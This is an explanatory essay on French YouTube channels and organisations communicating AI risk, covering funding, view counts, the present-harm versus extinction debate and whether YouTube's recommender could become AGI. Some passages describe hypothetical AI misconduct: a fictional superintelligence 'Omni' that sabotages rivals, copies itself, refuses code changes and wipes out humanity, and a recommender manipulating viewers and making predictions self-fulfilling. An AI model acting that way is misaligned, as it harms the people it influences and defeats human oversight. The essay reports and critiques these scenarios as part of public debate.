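Fourquet is one of several French-language video makers who cover the risks of AI. Most of the others focus more on future systems than he does. Hoang's Science4All has 240,000 subscribers, about three times as many as The Flares and six times as many as Chez Anatole, although only the count for The Flares is dated.

Gaëtan Selle co-founded The Flares, a channel about the future of humanity that recently turned towards AI safety. In a funding application from spring 2026, Selle reported nearly 80,000 subscribers and about 8 million views over roughly eight years. The channel earned about $500 in a year from crowdfunding and YouTube revenue. In 2025, Selle made only one video essay and around ten podcast episodes. A $6,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and a two-month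 fellowship then helped Selle make five of each in the first months of 2026.

Chez Anatole, a science channel with more than 40,000 subscribers, has also made AI safety its main subject. Its creator says that "little to none" of the good English-language material exists in French. This slightly understates the work of other French channels, such as Monsieur Phi, Thibaut Giraud's philosophy channel. Giraud's 2025 book on language models opens with the thesis that humans have lost their monopoly on language. According to *Robots parleurs*, Anselin's 2026 review of the book, these models seem to build an internal representation of what they talk about rather than just repeating fragments of text at random.

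Shaïman Thürler's podcast and channel, Le Futurologue, addresses both kinds of worry. It has run two interviews with Hoang and has also covered deepfakes, automation as an existential risk and the demands of Pause IA, a French group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. In a question-and-answer episode, Thürler responded to the complaint that the channel focuses too much on AI's dangers and neglects its potential.

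*What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (2025), a list for people who want to work in the field, includes Science4All, Monsieur Phi, The Flares and Le Futurologue, but not Après la bière. This suggests that the channel wasn't well known among English-speaking AI safety organisers, but little else, because the French entries come from one reader's comment, the list is labelled incomplete, and Chez Anatole is missing too. A reader who thinks of AI safety as a problem of future systems might also know Fourquet's channel well but not think to suggest it.

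### Advising creators who already have an audience

The most-watched French video on AI risk in that list came from Ego, a YouTuber who already had a large audience. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, spent about 20 hours checking facts, refining arguments and suggesting angles for it. The video passed 4 million views in its first months and had nearly 5 million by late 2025.

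CeSIA reasons that research on AI risk is already plentiful, but that the organisations producing it struggle to build an audience. It therefore approaches creators whom viewers already trust, advises them for free and offers to connect them with experts. It leaves the tone to them but tries to influence the framing. It steered Ego away from a message it considered too gloomy, because frightened viewers may give up if nobody tells them what they can do.

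The creator's existing audience probably matters much more than the quality of the advice. CeSIA also spent about 10 hours advising on a video by IA Mania that got 25,000 views, or 2,500 per hour of advice, compared with 200,000 per hour for Ego. CeSIA acknowledges that it may have been lucky with Ego, and forecast a 50% chance of getting more than 2 million views from six months of full-time work.

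It estimated the cost at 1 cent per view, a quarter of its estimate for grants to the animation channel Kurzgesagt. But that figure is based on the average forecast of 3 to 4 million views. At the median forecast of 2 million, a budget of $36,000 comes to 1.8 cents per view. Neither figure includes what the creators spend on making the videos.

The drawback is that CeSIA loses control over the message. It expected about one video in six to fall below its standards. Fourquet fully controls the argument on Après la bière but does not have access to someone else's large audience.

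### Algorithms in use or systems nobody can control

Fourquet and Hoang's best argument for starting with recommendation algorithms is that billions of people already use them. Researchers can measure what the algorithms promote, and legislators can change the rules without first agreeing on when superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will arrive. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) supports similar priorities. It considers AI-assisted biological weapons, nuclear war and a superintelligence that pursues its goals regardless of human survival, but suggests that the most credible danger may be unemployment, disinformation and social division.

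People whose main concern is loss of control can accept all of this and still disagree about priorities, because a society can recover from a bad information system, at least in principle, but not from extinction. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct." The essay criticises a survey about adapting to AI for taking humanity's survival for granted despite significant expert concern.

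The argument for spending time on extinction risk is strong if the risk is more than negligible and people can do something about it. But it doesn't justify working on nothing else, because an hour spent on recommendation algorithms may achieve more, and a polarised public may be worse at governing powerful AI.

NVO's *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), an article in a French trade-union magazine, argues that research has repeatedly refuted the idea that AI could cause human extinction, and that the idea survives because it helps technology companies steer public debate and influence regulation. The concern about lobbying is reasonable, but a warning can be true even if companies benefit from it, and "refuted" is too strong for a forecast about systems that don't exist yet. Some of the warnings also come with demands that would be very inconvenient for the companies.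 For example, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

JulienG, a viewer of The Flares, raised a more detailed objection after YouTube recommended a video about a superintelligence called Omni. In the video, Omni sabotages its competitors, spreads everywhere and eventually wipes out humanity in pursuit of a single goal. *L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime* (JulienG, 2026) argues that this story depends on several hidden assumptions.

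One is that there would be only one such AI. To survive accidents, it would need copies of itself, and the copies would have to agree on what to do even when the network between them failed. Engineers of distributed systems know this problem well, and every solution is a compromise between keeping the copies consistent and keeping them all running. JulienG also expects copies in different robots to have different experiences and diverge.

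Another assumption is that the AI has a fixed, unlimited goal. JulienG accepts the standard argument that a capable AI would protect itself and gather resources, since these help with almost any goal. But an AI that wanted to reach some state and then stop would have no reason to take over everything, and training seems more likely to produce a tangle of changing preferences. JulienG also points out a tension in the plot, since Omni refuses any change to its code for fear of losing its goal, yet designs its own successors.

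These are good objections to Omni but weaker ones to loss of control in general. Companies already run huge distributed systems despite the compromises. Several AIs could also cooperate against human interests, or do great damage while competing with each other. Tangled preferences aren't necessarily safe either. JulienG's alternative, in which the AI leaves people in peace and goes to space, is openly speculative.

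### Where Fourquet and Hoang stand

The programmes of Fourquet's 2026 talks show his priorities clearly, but not his view of extinction warnings or a pause in AI development. At Belval, he complained that AI's power over what people read and watch is neglected. That complaint would apply equally to a chatbot that selects and summarises the news, but the talk's stated target was the recommendation algorithm.

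Hoang has a longer record on large models. With El Mhamdi, he co-wrote *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), which cites work on privacy in machine learning, anti-Muslim bias in language models and the QAnon conspiracy theory. Like those in *Le fabuleux chantier*, these are problems that people can already suffer from or exploit. Hoang's concern with present harms therefore extends to the technology behind chatbots.

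In an undated interview with Le Futurologue, Hoang spent about four minutes on whether to pause AI. A segment of about 21 minutes covered competitiveness and safety, cybercrime and a "presumption of non-compliance", under which a system would count as breaking the rules until its maker showed otherwise. If regulators applied this presumption strictly to new AI models, it could have much the same effect as a pause, since a company that couldn't prove compliance couldn't release its model. Unlike a pause, it could also apply to algorithms that platforms already use.

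The two camps overlap in other ways. Le Futurologue's episode on Pause IA covers persuasion by AI, cybercrime and the "autocracy" of large technology companies, all subjects that would fit on Après la bière. In a May 2026 post about the dangers of AI, Obsant (2026) listed Hoang alongside Maxime Fournes, the president of Pause IA. *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (Jahier, 2026), an issue of a Belgian journal, includes both an interview with Fournes and articles on exploited labour and the future of democracy. The two camps probably disagree mainly about where to spend limited time and attention, because a pause on new models would leave today's feeds as they are and Tournesol can't restrain a superintelligence.

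### Could YouTube's algorithm become the dangerous system?

Hoang once linked the two concerns. Around the time of Tournesol's launch, he thought it quite likely that within about ten years YouTube's recommendation algorithm would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person. If so, Tournesol would be a direct attempt to align a future AGI.

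The argument starts with Google's financial incentive to keep making the model larger, since better predictions keep people watching. To predict viewers well, the model must capture a lot about human behaviour, and YouTube's videos contain a lot of information about the world, including YouTube itself.

Such a system might also learn to make its predictions come true. For example, it could show millions of people a video predicting that a company's shares will crash, and they would cause the crash by selling. A small influence on each of two billion users could matter as much as a large influence on a few leaders.

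AI researchers and other readers raised several objections to the idea online. One was that developers usually train a predictive model on past data, which the model can't affect, so training doesn't favour self-fulfilling predictions. Defenders of the argument replied that this changes with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Researchers had tried this method on YouTube, though outsiders couldn't tell whether the main algorithm used it. Such a system could learn which videos make a particular viewer more partisan, and so keep that viewer watching, without any concept of society or polarisation.

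Cost was another objection. If computing already took a tenth of the revenue from recommendations, a model 100 times as expensive would need ten times the revenue to break even. One sceptic doubted that better recommendations could earn that much, but then became less sure because the language model GPT-3 was so much better than its smaller predecessor.

Others asked whether a system that can only recommend existing videos could do much harm. Hoang answered that YouTube has so many videos that one is probably close to whatever message the system would need. This argument works for broad persuasion, but much less well for a task like designing a better AI.

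The most convincing objection was that YouTube isn't trying to build an AGI, so a company that is will probably build one first. Defenders largely conceded this, and the objection has held up well, since the most general systems today are language models from companies that set out to build them.

A more modest version of the argument still holds, since YouTube's algorithm is already an alignment problem even if it never becomes an AGI. Tournesol's comparisons also give alignment researchers real human judgments, including mistakes and possible attacks, on which to test their methods. Such tests would be useful for future systems too, but a method's success on video rankings is not evidence that it would control a much more capable AI.

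### Do the videos change minds?

Some evidence suggests that Ego's video reached people outside the usual AI safety audience. Clément Dumas, who commented on CeSIA's funding application, said that family members asked questions about it and that many students at a university talk had already seen it. The French broadcaster TF1 also contacted CeSIA for an internal presentation. Another commenter noted that the video had more than 300,000 likes, or about 7.6% of its views, compared with an average of 3.4% for the YouTuber MrBeast.

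But likes and views measure engagement, which Fourquet and Hoang don't trust platforms to optimise. A viewer can like a video because it confirms what they already thought. According to the 2025 list, Ego's video may have reached more than 10% of French adults. That estimate is too high, because France has roughly 54 million adults, and 5 million views would be about 9% of them even if every view came from a different adult in France. JulienG's reaction to The Flares shows that someone can watch a video closely, admire its production and come away unconvinced.

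CeSIA planned to compare messages and formats, analyse comments and count media mentions. This would help it find videos that attract attention, but commenters are not typical viewers. To measure persuasion, researchers could randomly assign people to watch a video on AI risk or one on an unrelated subject, then ask both groups about AI several weeks later. Selle wants viewers to contact their elected officials through Pause IA's website. Counting those messages would at least measure action, though many might come from people who were already worried.

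Supporters of French outreach cite a figure from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a survey of people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. In answers about where they had first heard of the movement, 17 people named YouTube, and 9 of them cited Monsieur Phi or Science4All. That is a large share for two French channels in an international movement, and good evidence that they introduced at least a few people to it.

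The sample is far too small to say much more. Even if those 17 people had been sampled at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%, and a few enthusiastic fans could have changed the result. The survey only reached people who had become involved in effective altruism. It can't show how many viewers heard about the movement on these channels and ignored it, or whether the nine would have found it anyway. Hearing about the movement on a channel also doesn't mean that the channel changed someone's mind about AI.

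The survey's nine answers concern two other channels, not Après la bière, and effective altruism is a different subject from recommendation algorithms. Hoang's work with Fourquet doesn't mean Science4All's result applies to Après la bière, since a viewer of one channel may never have seen the other.
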